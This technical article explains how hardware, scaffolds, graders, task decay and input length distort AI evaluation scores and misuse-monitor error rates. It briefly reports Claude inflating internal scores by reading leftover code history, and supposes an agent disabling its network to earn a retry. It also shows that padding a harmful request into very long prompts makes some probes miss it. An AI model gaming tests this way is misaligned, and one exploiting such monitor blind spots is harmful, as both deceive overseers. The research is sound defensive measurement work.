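# Detecting environment-dependent drift in deployed AI evaluation harnesses and monitors

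## How the surroundings get into a measurement of an AI system

Developers test an AI system before release, and many keep measuring it while people use it. The tests produce scores, such as the share of programming tasks the system completes, while measurement in use produces rates, such as the share of conversations in which someone seems to want help with a crime. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons to keep measuring after release: controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input at different times.

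An evaluation harness or monitor is software that runs on particular machines, often calls other AI models, and takes in whatever users send. When one of these conditions changes, a score or rate can move even though the AI system has stayed the same, or stay level while the system gets worse. This is environment-dependent drift. Detecting it means separating the AI system's effect on a measurement from the effect of the surroundings.

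### Harness, monitor and judge

An evaluation harness is the software and machines that give an AI system its tasks, run it and score the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* discusses SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. For each task, the harness gives the system a problem report from a public Python project, lets it edit the code, and runs the project's tests. A repair counts if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. The percentage of tasks solved should reflect how often the system can repair real software.

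A monitor works on live traffic, the stream of messages and tasks that reaches a deployed system. For example, a small classifier might score every message to a chatbot from 0 to 1, with higher scores for messages that look more like requests for help with malware. Messages that score above some cut-off go to a human reviewer. Other monitors are probes, which read the model's internal activations, or second language models, which read an agent's actions. Operators want a monitor to identify individual bad cases and to provide an estimate of how much misuse there is.

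A judge is a language model that grades outputs, usually where no simple test can. Its grade stands in for a careful human's. Anthropic gives the example of Descript, whose agent edits videos. Descript moved from manual grading to language-model judges that use its product team's criteria and that people recalibrate periodically. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats judges as noisy measuring instruments whose verdicts vary with the prompt, the rubric, the language and the evaluation settings. It also warns that when models grade other models' grading, they can amplify a systematic preference, such as one for fluency over accuracy. Many harnesses and some monitors contain a judge, so any change in the judge affects their readings.

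### What a reading is made of

One equation covers all three instruments:

R = f(Q, I, E) + ε

R is the reading. Q is the true quantity being measured, such as the system's real success rate or the real share of misuse. I is the instrument, which consists of its code, prompts, grading rules and cut-offs. E is the environment, for example memory limits, serving software or the length of inputs. ε is noise, which differs between two runs even when everything else is equal. Whoever reads the dashboard sees only R, so if R changes, they cannot tell from R alone which of the other terms changed.

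Anthropic reports a large shift in a score that came mostly or wholly from outside the model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found faults in the evaluation, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key read "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model acts as an agent), it scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much of the gain came from each change. The scaffold is arguably part of the system under test, in which case some of the gain was a real improvement.

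The environment can also inflate a system's score. In some internal evaluations, Claude did better than it should have because it looked through the code history that earlier trials had left on the machine.

A measured success rate is noisier when trials share surroundings that affect their results. A hundred independent trials of a system that succeeds half the time give a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the trials run on one machine that is short of memory, they tend to fail together. A correlation of only 0.1 between trials raises the standard error to about 16.5 points, and more trials under the same conditions could never bring it below about 16. The size of such hardware effects in practice has to be measured by experiment.

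### Two terms from metrology

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, criticises AI evaluation for having little metrology, the science of measurement. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, likewise calls for metrology that would make measurements of AI risk precise and repeatable. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organisations, already provides some of the vocabulary.

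JCGM's *2.52 influence quantity* defines an influence quantity as one that does not affect the quantity being measured but changes the relation between the instrument's indication and the measurement result. One example is the temperature of a micrometer, a gauge for small lengths, while it measures a rod. A warm micrometer expands and gives a different reading for the same rod. The example excludes the rod's own temperature because that can be part of the definition of the quantity being measured. The length of a rod at 20 °C is a different quantity from its length at 30 °C.

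Environmental variables in AI measurement can be influence quantities in this sense, or, like the rod's temperature, part of what is being measured. Suppose a harness caps a coding agent's memory at 2 gigabytes. If the question is how well the agent can code, the cap is an influence quantity. If the agent runs under the same cap in the product, and the question is how well the product works, the cap is part of what is being measured, and removing it would make the measurement invalid. Evaluators therefore have to state what the score is for before they can classify the conditions properly.

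*Influence quantity* (2001), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, adds that influence quantities can originate in the measured system as well as in the equipment or the environment. Input length is an example, because it is a property of the traffic that a monitor measures. According to the entry, calibration depends on these quantities, so a user must know whether they lie within the specified range before assigning a result.

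JCGM's *4.22 variation due to an influence quantity* defines the size of the effect as the difference in indication, for a given measured value, when the influence quantity changes from one value to another. In the notation above, it is f(Q, I, E₂) − f(Q, I, E₁). Measuring it requires holding Q constant, which is easy with a rod but hard with live traffic.

JCGM's definition of *instrumental drift* (4.21) is narrower than the everyday meaning of "drift". It covers a continuous or incremental change in the indication over time that comes from the instrument's own properties. A note excludes changes in the measured quantity and in any recognised influence quantity, so I changes while Q and E stay fixed.

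That line is hard to draw for AI instruments because another company often runs the judge as a service. As *Who Drifted* (2026) points out, a new version of the judge or an update to its prompt can change its scoring without notice, so an alarm could mean either that the system got worse or that the judge changed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports drift even when the requests were byte-identical, every recorded metadata field was constant, and the requests went to one dated snapshot name, the label a provider gives to a supposedly fixed version of a model. A customer in that position cannot tell whether the model, the serving software or the hardware changed. It is more practical to use *instrument drift* for any change over time in how a harness, monitor or judge converts the same reality into a reading, and *system drift* for a real change in the AI system's behaviour.

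The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps both metrological terms. Metrology and AI research do not yet share a common language, and the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) list shared AI terminology among the needs that emerged from a workshop.

### From scores to a flagged share

A monitor's score turns into a flag at a threshold: the monitor flags every message that scores at or above it. The true positive rate is the share of bad messages that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, or at least cannot reduce either. Prevalence is the share of all messages that are in fact bad. Together these three numbers fix what the operator sees:

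flagged share = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Suppose a monitor has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and the prevalence of bad messages on its service is 1%. Out of 100,000 messages a day, it flags 900 of the 1,000 bad ones and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones. That makes 2,880 flags, or 2.88% of traffic, and more than two thirds of them are false alarms even though nothing has gone wrong.

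Now suppose users start pasting long documents into the chat. A long harmless message contains more text that may resemble malware, so the false positive rate doubles to 0.04. The monitor still catches 900 bad messages, but it flags 3,960 harmless ones, and the flagged share rises to 4.86%. This looks like a surge in misuse. An analyst who corrected the figure with the old error rates would estimate prevalence at 3.25%, more than three times the true value.

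The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common summary of a monitor's quality, barely reflects the change. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad message scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. If the scores of bad and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of the monitor in the example falls only from 0.991 to 0.984 while its false alarms double. Raising every score by the same amount would not change the AUROC at all, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on the threshold.

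The flagged share is also much more sensitive to the false positive rate than to the true positive rate. Because 99% of messages are harmless, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 0.99 points to the flagged share, while lowering the true positive rate by one point subtracts only 0.01. With a false positive rate of 2%, a monitor that no longer caught any bad messages would still flag 1.98% of traffic.

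### Three changes in traffic

When messages get longer, the mix of inputs changes, but any given message still deserves the label it would have received last month. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it can raise or lower either error rate.

The monitor is meant to detect changes in prevalence (label shift), where the proportion of bad messages changes but bad and harmless messages each look the same as before. Both error rates therefore stay the same, and each extra percentage point of prevalence adds 0.88 percentage points to the flagged share. If misuse rose to 3.25% of traffic, the flagged share would be 4.86%, the same as the longer inputs produced.

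The definition of a bad message can also change, which is called concept shift. Suppose the operator rewrites its usage policy and bans a type of request that arrives 1,000 times a day. The monitor predates the ban and flags these requests at the same 2% rate as harmless text. Bad messages now make up 2% of traffic, and the monitor catches 920 of 2,000, so its true positive rate has dropped to 0.46. The flagged share stays at 2.88% because the messages and their scores have not changed.

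By the same arithmetic, the flagged share can stay flat while misuse rises. If 1,000 new malware requests a day replace harmless messages, and the monitor flags their wording no more often than ordinary text, misuse doubles but the flagged share stays at 2.88%. The number of bad messages the monitor misses rises from 100 a day to 1,080.

| Case, per 100,000 messages | Bad messages | Bad and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Flagged share |
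|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 2.88% |
| Longer inputs | 1,000 | 900 | 3,960 | 4.86% |
| Real surge, same error rates | 3,250 | 2,925 | 1,935 | 4.86% |
| Misuse doubles in a form the monitor misses | 2,000 | 920 | 1,960 | 2.88% |

Someone has to label a sample of messages, including some that the monitor did not flag, to tell longer inputs from a surge in misuse, or an ordinary day from one on which misuse doubled.

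The same equation gives a judge's pass rate, with good answers in place of bad messages. If 70% of a system's answers are good, a judge that passes 95% of good answers and 10% of poor ones produces a pass rate of 69.5%. If a new version of the judge passes 25% of the poor ones, the pass rate rises to 74% even though the system has not improved.

### The order of the work

Detecting drift starts with listing the conditions that could affect a measurement. For language models that label data, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends pinning the provider, model name and version, numerical precision, batch size and device, though customers of a hosted model typically cannot control the precision. A monitor's list must also include features of the traffic, such as input length.

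Next, the operator sets a baseline by taking repeated readings while nothing is changing. Some of these readings use reference items, a fixed set of cases with trusted labels. The operator then checks against the baseline on a schedule and after every known change, and needs more than one kind of check. In the running example, old reference items of ordinary length would score just as before because the monitor itself has not changed. The operator would need labels on current traffic to detect the doubled false positive rate.

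Operators then use a rule to decide whether a difference is large enough to raise an alarm. After an alarm, they look for the cause in the system, the judge or the traffic, and then act on it, which may mean moving a threshold, rolling back a judge or restating old results. They would benefit from planning this response in advance. A participant in the workshops behind the review by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly.

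## Finding which conditions move an evaluation score

A coding evaluation score depends on many machines and programs besides the model. The harness starts a container (an isolated software environment) on a computer, installs packages and sends a prompt to the model, which may run in another company's data centre. It then runs the commands the model returns, stops the attempt if it reaches the time limit and runs a scoring script on the result. To find out which of these steps affect the score, evaluators can list every component between the model and the score, vary one at a time with the same model and tasks, and record how the score changes.

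### The procedure

| Component | What to write down | A change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Processor type, number of cores, container software | Another machine type or cloud provider |
| Memory | Guaranteed amount, and the amount at which the system kills the container | 3 times and 5 times the specified amount |
| Time limit | Limit per task, and whether installation and waiting count towards it | Twice the limit, then much more |
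| Concurrency | Number of attempts that share a machine | One attempt per machine |
| Network | Sites the agent can reach, bandwidth | Lower bandwidth |
| Packages | Exact versions | A fresh installation with today's versions |
| Live websites and services | Address, date and response | Recorded responses in place of live ones |
| Serving endpoint | Provider, interface, model name, token limits | Another provider of the same model |
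| Scaffold | Version, tools, treatment of long histories | A minimal scaffold |
| Prompt template | Full text, including the system message | A rewording with the same meaning |
| Scoring script | Version, judge prompt, share of attempts graded | The previous version, on saved outputs |

The middle column can also serve as a record to publish with the score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says scores are comparable only when evaluators pin and disclose the operating system image, application versions and scaffold packages. It also recommends logging whatever agents retrieve from the live web.

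Call the starting configuration (e₁, e₂, …, eₖ) and the score it produces S. The effect of changing the first component is

Δ₁ = S(e₁′, e₂, …, eₖ) − S(e₁, e₂, …, eₖ)

When one setting changes while the model and tasks stay fixed, the resulting difference in score is what metrologists call variation due to an influence quantity. To measure it, the evaluator should alternate runs under the old and new settings. If all the old-setting runs happen on Monday and all the new ones on Tuesday, a slow network on Tuesday will look like an effect of the setting. The evaluator also needs to repeat runs with nothing changed to find out how much the score varies by chance.

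Results for individual tasks are worth keeping as well as the total, because gains and losses cancel in the total. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which rephrases benchmark problems and asks the same model again, counts newly right and newly wrong answers separately. Suppose that after a package update, an agent solves 12 of 100 tasks that it used to fail and fails 9 that it used to solve. The score rises by only 3 points although 21 results changed. If each of those 21 was equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of √21, or about 4.6 points, so a gain of 3 is weak evidence that the update helps. If the agent had instead gained three tasks and lost none, the evaluator could probably find the reason by reading those three transcripts.

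With two settings for each of the eleven components, the procedure takes 12 configurations, while testing every combination would take 2,048. However, it can miss a setting that matters only when another has a certain value. Evaluators can then test the components with large effects in pairs.

### Memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Anthropic ran it after finding that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

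The cause was how the cluster enforced memory and processor limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of each for every task, but container software takes two values, a guaranteed allocation and a limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's hosting provider tolerated such spikes.

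Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% of attempts at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a cap. Between 1x and 3x, however, scores varied within noise (p = 0.40, meaning that differences at least this large would arise 40% of the time if the setting had no effect). Scores rose above 3x, and without a cap the model scored 6 points higher than at 1x (p < 0.01).

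Extra memory affects the score differently below and above about 3x. Up to that point, it mostly prevents accidental kills. Few of the rescued attempts succeeded, because most of the agents that crashed at 1x were not on the way to a correct solution. Above 3x, extra memory lets agents solve the tasks in new ways. From 3x to no cap, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, this would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must come largely from attempts that had been failing without an infrastructure error.

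For example, one task asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing Python's standard data science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs little memory. Both approaches can succeed when the limit is generous, but a tight limit favours the second.

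The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems 10 times each at several memory sizes. The score at 5x was 1.54 points higher than at 1x, but Anthropic gives no p-value for the difference. With 2,270 independent attempts per setting, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 1.5 points, so the gain alone is weak evidence of an effect, although scores rose with every increase in memory. On Terminal-Bench, the effect on other Claude models was in the same direction but varied in size. Anthropic saw similar trends in other companies' models but did not test them rigorously.

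Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, and suspected that the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. They did not measure this. To measure it, an evaluator would have to run the same configuration at fixed hours over many days and log response times alongside the scores.

### Time limits and shared machines

Slow responses can lower a score because waiting uses up the time an agent has for its task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, package installation, slow replies and repeated requests all count against the same time limit as problem solving. The paper also identifies two conditions that outsiders rarely see: the capacity of the service that runs the model, and the packing of several projects onto one machine. Removing the memory limits and the agents' time limits together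 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points across models, but the separate effect of each limit is unknown. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, varied the time limit separately. More than half of their failed attempts had ended in a timeout. They gave agents up to 32 times the standard limit and compared two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own baseline, Terminus-2. At the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. At 32 times the limit, most of that gap disappeared, and for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had therefore scored lower mainly because it was slower, and an evaluator who varied only the scaffold would have mistaken that slowness for a lack of ability.

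### The scaffold and ARC-AGI-3

Time cannot explain every scaffold effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, scored on how few actions a player needs compared with humans. When the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026, it published two headline scores, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer.

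The headline pair also differs in how much reasoning the model was set to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at all six levels, so the two causes can be separated:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
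| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At the same reasoning effort, changing the harness adds between 36 and 81 points. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points under the Standard harness but by only 3 under the Provider Adapter, where they have almost no room left to rise. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run without averaging, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be chance, but chance does not explain a gap of at least 36 points in all six rows.

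The likely mechanism is the model's memory of earlier steps. Two months earlier, OpenAI had examined the official harness with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old messages instead of deleting them, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter gave Astra the same two features. Both comparisons turn the features on together, so neither shows how much each one contributed.

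According to ARC Prize, the Standard figure is for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter figure shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. OpenAI, which benefits from the higher figure, recommends comparing models under the settings it uses in its own products, which it says best match real use.

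ARC Prize has reason to be wary of elaborate scaffolds. The Decoder reported when the benchmark launched that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, whose features are not specific to any game. A score from either the Provider Adapter or the Standard harness is usable if it is compared only with scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

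Scaffold effects on SWE-bench Verified are smaller but still large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores also depend on the hosting company and interface used to reach the model. Epoch AI ran the same open models through several hosting companies and found that some returned rate-limit errors or cut-off answers, which its experiment scored as failures. It also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

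### Prompts and grading code

The wording of the prompt may hardly affect scores on a simple test. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with different prompts and sampling temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the standard error is about 3 points, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference.

Prompts matter more when another program has to read the answer. Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study for an ICLR 2026 workshop, treats prompt edits as configuration changes. The task required an answer in three sections, and Zhu stated this requirement more plainly in some prompts than in others. Zhu saved all the outputs and had models from three companies grade one another's work. Because the outputs stayed fixed, Zhu could later change the judge's prompt and know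 that any change in the score came from the judge.

According to *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, answers broke the required format in 8 of 48 gradings when the prompt stated the format explicitly and in 34 of 48 when it was left implicit. The mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. Changing the judge's prompt had an even larger effect in one group of eight Gemini outputs, which ChatGPT graded with three versions of that prompt. With the first version, ChatGPT marked all eight as breaking the format, and the mean score was 0. With the second and third versions, it marked none as breaking the format, and the mean scores were 8 and 10.

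This second result weakens the first. If the first judge prompt was also the baseline for the main comparison, as its number (v0) suggests, then 8 of the 34 failures disappear under either later version. The samples are also small, and edits further from the original did not consistently do more harm. Some versions kept the format better than the baseline did. The study shows that a judge's prompt can determine a score, but its numbers are a poor guide to how much a typical edit would change one. Zhu advises evaluators to pin the judge's version and never pool scores from different versions.

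Grading code that doesn't use a language model can go wrong just as badly. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on airline customer-service tasks with two scaffolds, one general-purpose and one written for the test. On 41 tasks involving the database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to code that graded an attempt only if the conversation ended in a recognised way. The general scaffold often ended conversations differently, so the code graded only 51% of its attempts, against 98% for the other scaffold, and recorded the rest as failures.

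When Liu rescored the saved conversations with the test's own rule, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Much of that gain came from tasks that only read the database, because the rule passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the fault and added a warning to the results.

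Running a new version of the grader on old outputs tests the grader without any new model calls, though the regrading needs checking too. Liu did this for another benchmark, τ²-bench, where a correct and announced fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. On four other saved files, the new code failed to recognise the type of agent and left out some of its tools, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program warned about individual calls but still printed a score. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that the code actually graded, which would have exposed the airline fault immediately.

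### Tasks that decay

A task can change even when the evaluator changes nothing. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Of the repaired tasks, 12 relied on a package, public interface or web content that had changed since release. Sixteen had instructions that did not match the scoring tests, and eight had problems with memory, time or other parts of the environment (some tasks had more than one defect).

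They check for decay by rebuilding the task's environment and rerunning the reference solution, a known correct answer that passed at release. The solution failed on all 12 decayed tasks. Language models that audited the same tasks were much less reliable at detecting decay. Their agreement about which tasks had decayed was low, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

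When Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions, agents' scores changed by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, although the ranking stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.958). Decay seems to explain little of the change. It was the only defect in eight tasks. After the repair, the average pass rate fell in six of them, rose in one and stayed level in one. In five of the eight, the only listed repair was to the reference solution, which agents do not use. Agents can often work around a changed package that would break a fixed script.

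The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on a task whose grader had been accepting wrong answers because a broken build had left it with nothing to compare them against. Decay can therefore inflate a score, so evaluators would benefit from also keeping a known wrong solution for each task and checking that it still fails.

Tasks that call live services can drift even when the calls still succeed. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) replayed 246 recorded sequences of actions against live servers that agents use as tools. Of the 938 calls they counted, 33% reproduced the recorded result, 67% succeeded but returned something different, and 0.4% failed because the server had changed. They excluded another 320 calls that failed for reasons they could not establish. The share that reproduced was 90% for developer tools but 19–25% for searches of scholarly and government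 sources, so the results of a later run would change far more on some topics than on others.

They address this by scoring agents against recorded responses. This keeps the score stable because every model gets the same response to the same call. But a call with no recorded response returns an error, even if the call was sensible, so the benchmark rejects some valid solutions.

Benchmark answers also go out of date. One benchmark from 2023 still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored answers in five factual question sets with answers retrieved from the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers disagreed with the retrieved ones. The 64% figure is doubtful because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no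 questions, where nearly two-thirds of those answers would have had to reverse. Some of the disagreement may come from retrieval errors, since reviewers judged the retrieval accurate in about 90% of the cases they checked.

When comparing models, the bigger problem is that outdated answers hurt some models more than others. On the same time-sensitive questions, Jiang and colleagues found that the benchmarks marked 17–24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers wrong even though they matched current facts, compared with 8–14% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model with more recent knowledge can therefore lose points relative to other models solely because the test's answers are outdated.

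### Nuisance or part of the test

Whether to remove the effect of a memory or time limit depends on what the score is for, as with the 2-gigabyte cap on a coding agent. Public benchmark designers rarely have a single product in mind, and they disagree about whether to remove these effects.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* leans towards treating resource limits as a nuisance, arguing that they mix the quality of the agent with the stability of the infrastructure. It treats the score without limits as an upper bound on what the model can do. The argument for keeping limits is that efficiency is a skill. A programmer whose solution needs ten times the available memory has not solved the problem, and a benchmark with unlimited resources cannot distinguish an efficient agent from a wasteful one.

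Some benchmarks decide whether to count a failure by its cause. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, excludes runs interrupted by an outside service or the infrastructure, but scores runs in which the agent itself exhausted the memory. *InfraBench* (2026) retries anything that fails during set-up but counts every failure once the agent can act, so an agent cannot earn a second attempt by disabling its own network connection.

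These rules work when the cause of a failure is clear. Under a tight memory limit it often isn't, because a harmless spike in memory use and a wasteful approach can both get the process killed. Excluding failures can also remove a lot of data. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents failed, they excluded attempts with infrastructure errors, which made up roughly 27% of the total. Evaluators should report the share of attempts they exclude next to the score.

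When a task's resource limit was too tight, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. Otherwise they stayed close to what the task's author had intended, since the limit is part of the difficulty. This guarantees that a known solution fits, but a different, equally correct solution may need more memory than the limit allows.

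Anthropic proposes setting two resource values for each task, a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. Evaluators would choose them so that scores at the two values agree within noise. The gap allows for accidental spikes, while the upper limit stops agents from succeeding by using unlimited memory. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests an upper limit of 3x, which cut infrastructure errors by nearly two-thirds without a detectable rise in the score. Until evaluators document and match these settings, it advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points.

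This is a sensible compromise, but "within noise" is a weak standard. Running fewer attempts increases the noise, which makes it easier for any ceiling to pass. A p-value of 0.40 means only that the experiment did not detect a difference, and scores across the moderate settings still differed by just under 2 points. Evaluators would do better to decide in advance on the largest acceptable difference and run enough attempts to rule out anything bigger. Ruling out a 2-point difference could take about 4,800 attempts per setting, or 54 for each of the 89 tasks.

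The right ceiling also depends on the agent. The Claude model in the experiment gained little between 1x and 3x, but a later model that installs heavier packages by default might gain a lot, so evaluators would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

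## Finding which conditions move a monitor's error rates

An operator can find out what moves a monitor's true and false positive rates the way an evaluator tests a harness, by changing one condition and keeping everything else fixed, including the threshold. The operator then compares both rates before and after the change. Input length, the version of the monitored model, and the number of steps in an agent's task often change in deployment. Most of the measurements below concern activation probes.

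### What a probe reads

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them, usually from a single layer. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results to get one score per token, and averages over the n tokens of the input:

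score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is the list of weights.

Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a small classifier. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute.

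A drawback of probes is that each one works on only one model. Its 500th weight applies to the 500th number in that model's list of activations, and the 500th number in another model's list means something else. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and lists of the same length.

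A probe also fits only the kinds of input it was trained on. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them mostly on real ones. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of data the probes would face in use improved them noticeably, which suggests the GPT-4o conversations had left something out.

### Longer inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on much longer inputs. The probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither the 3,175 training examples nor the data used to set the thresholds contained long prompts. For the test, the researchers added whole software repositories to short requests until the prompts came close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They placed the harmful request at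 the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
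| Rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as monitor | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The probes appear to perform similarly on short prompts, but on long ones they err in opposite directions, depending on how they combine individual token scores.

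Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack. A 100-token request is about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe uses a weighted average that favors tokens it has learned to treat as important, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens still add up. In Kramár and colleagues' results, this probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. This contradicts their description, at one point, of the probe's problem as flagging too many long inputs.

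A probe that takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt preserves the attack's signal, but it also reacts to any harmless passage that looks suspicious, and longer prompts contain more of these. The version in the table flagged about one in 90 short harmless prompts and four in five long ones.

The monitor in the running example flags 2.88% of 100,000 daily messages. Suppose a tenth of the harmful messages and a tenth of the harmless ones become this long. If the monitor handles long messages as the attention probe does, it flags only 2.60% of all messages and misses 178 harmful ones a day (90 short and 88 long) instead of 100.

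If the monitor instead handles the long messages like the highest-token probe, the flagged share jumps to 10.8%, even though the amount of misuse is the same in both cases. That jump would at least prompt someone to investigate, while a small dip could be mistaken for a fall in misuse.

Kramár and colleagues tried several remedies, including a rolling-window probe that can be trained without long prompts. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest, so a short attack isn't diluted and a single odd token matters less. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 designs. These designs were trained on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to score them, so their good result on long prompts is a less independent test.

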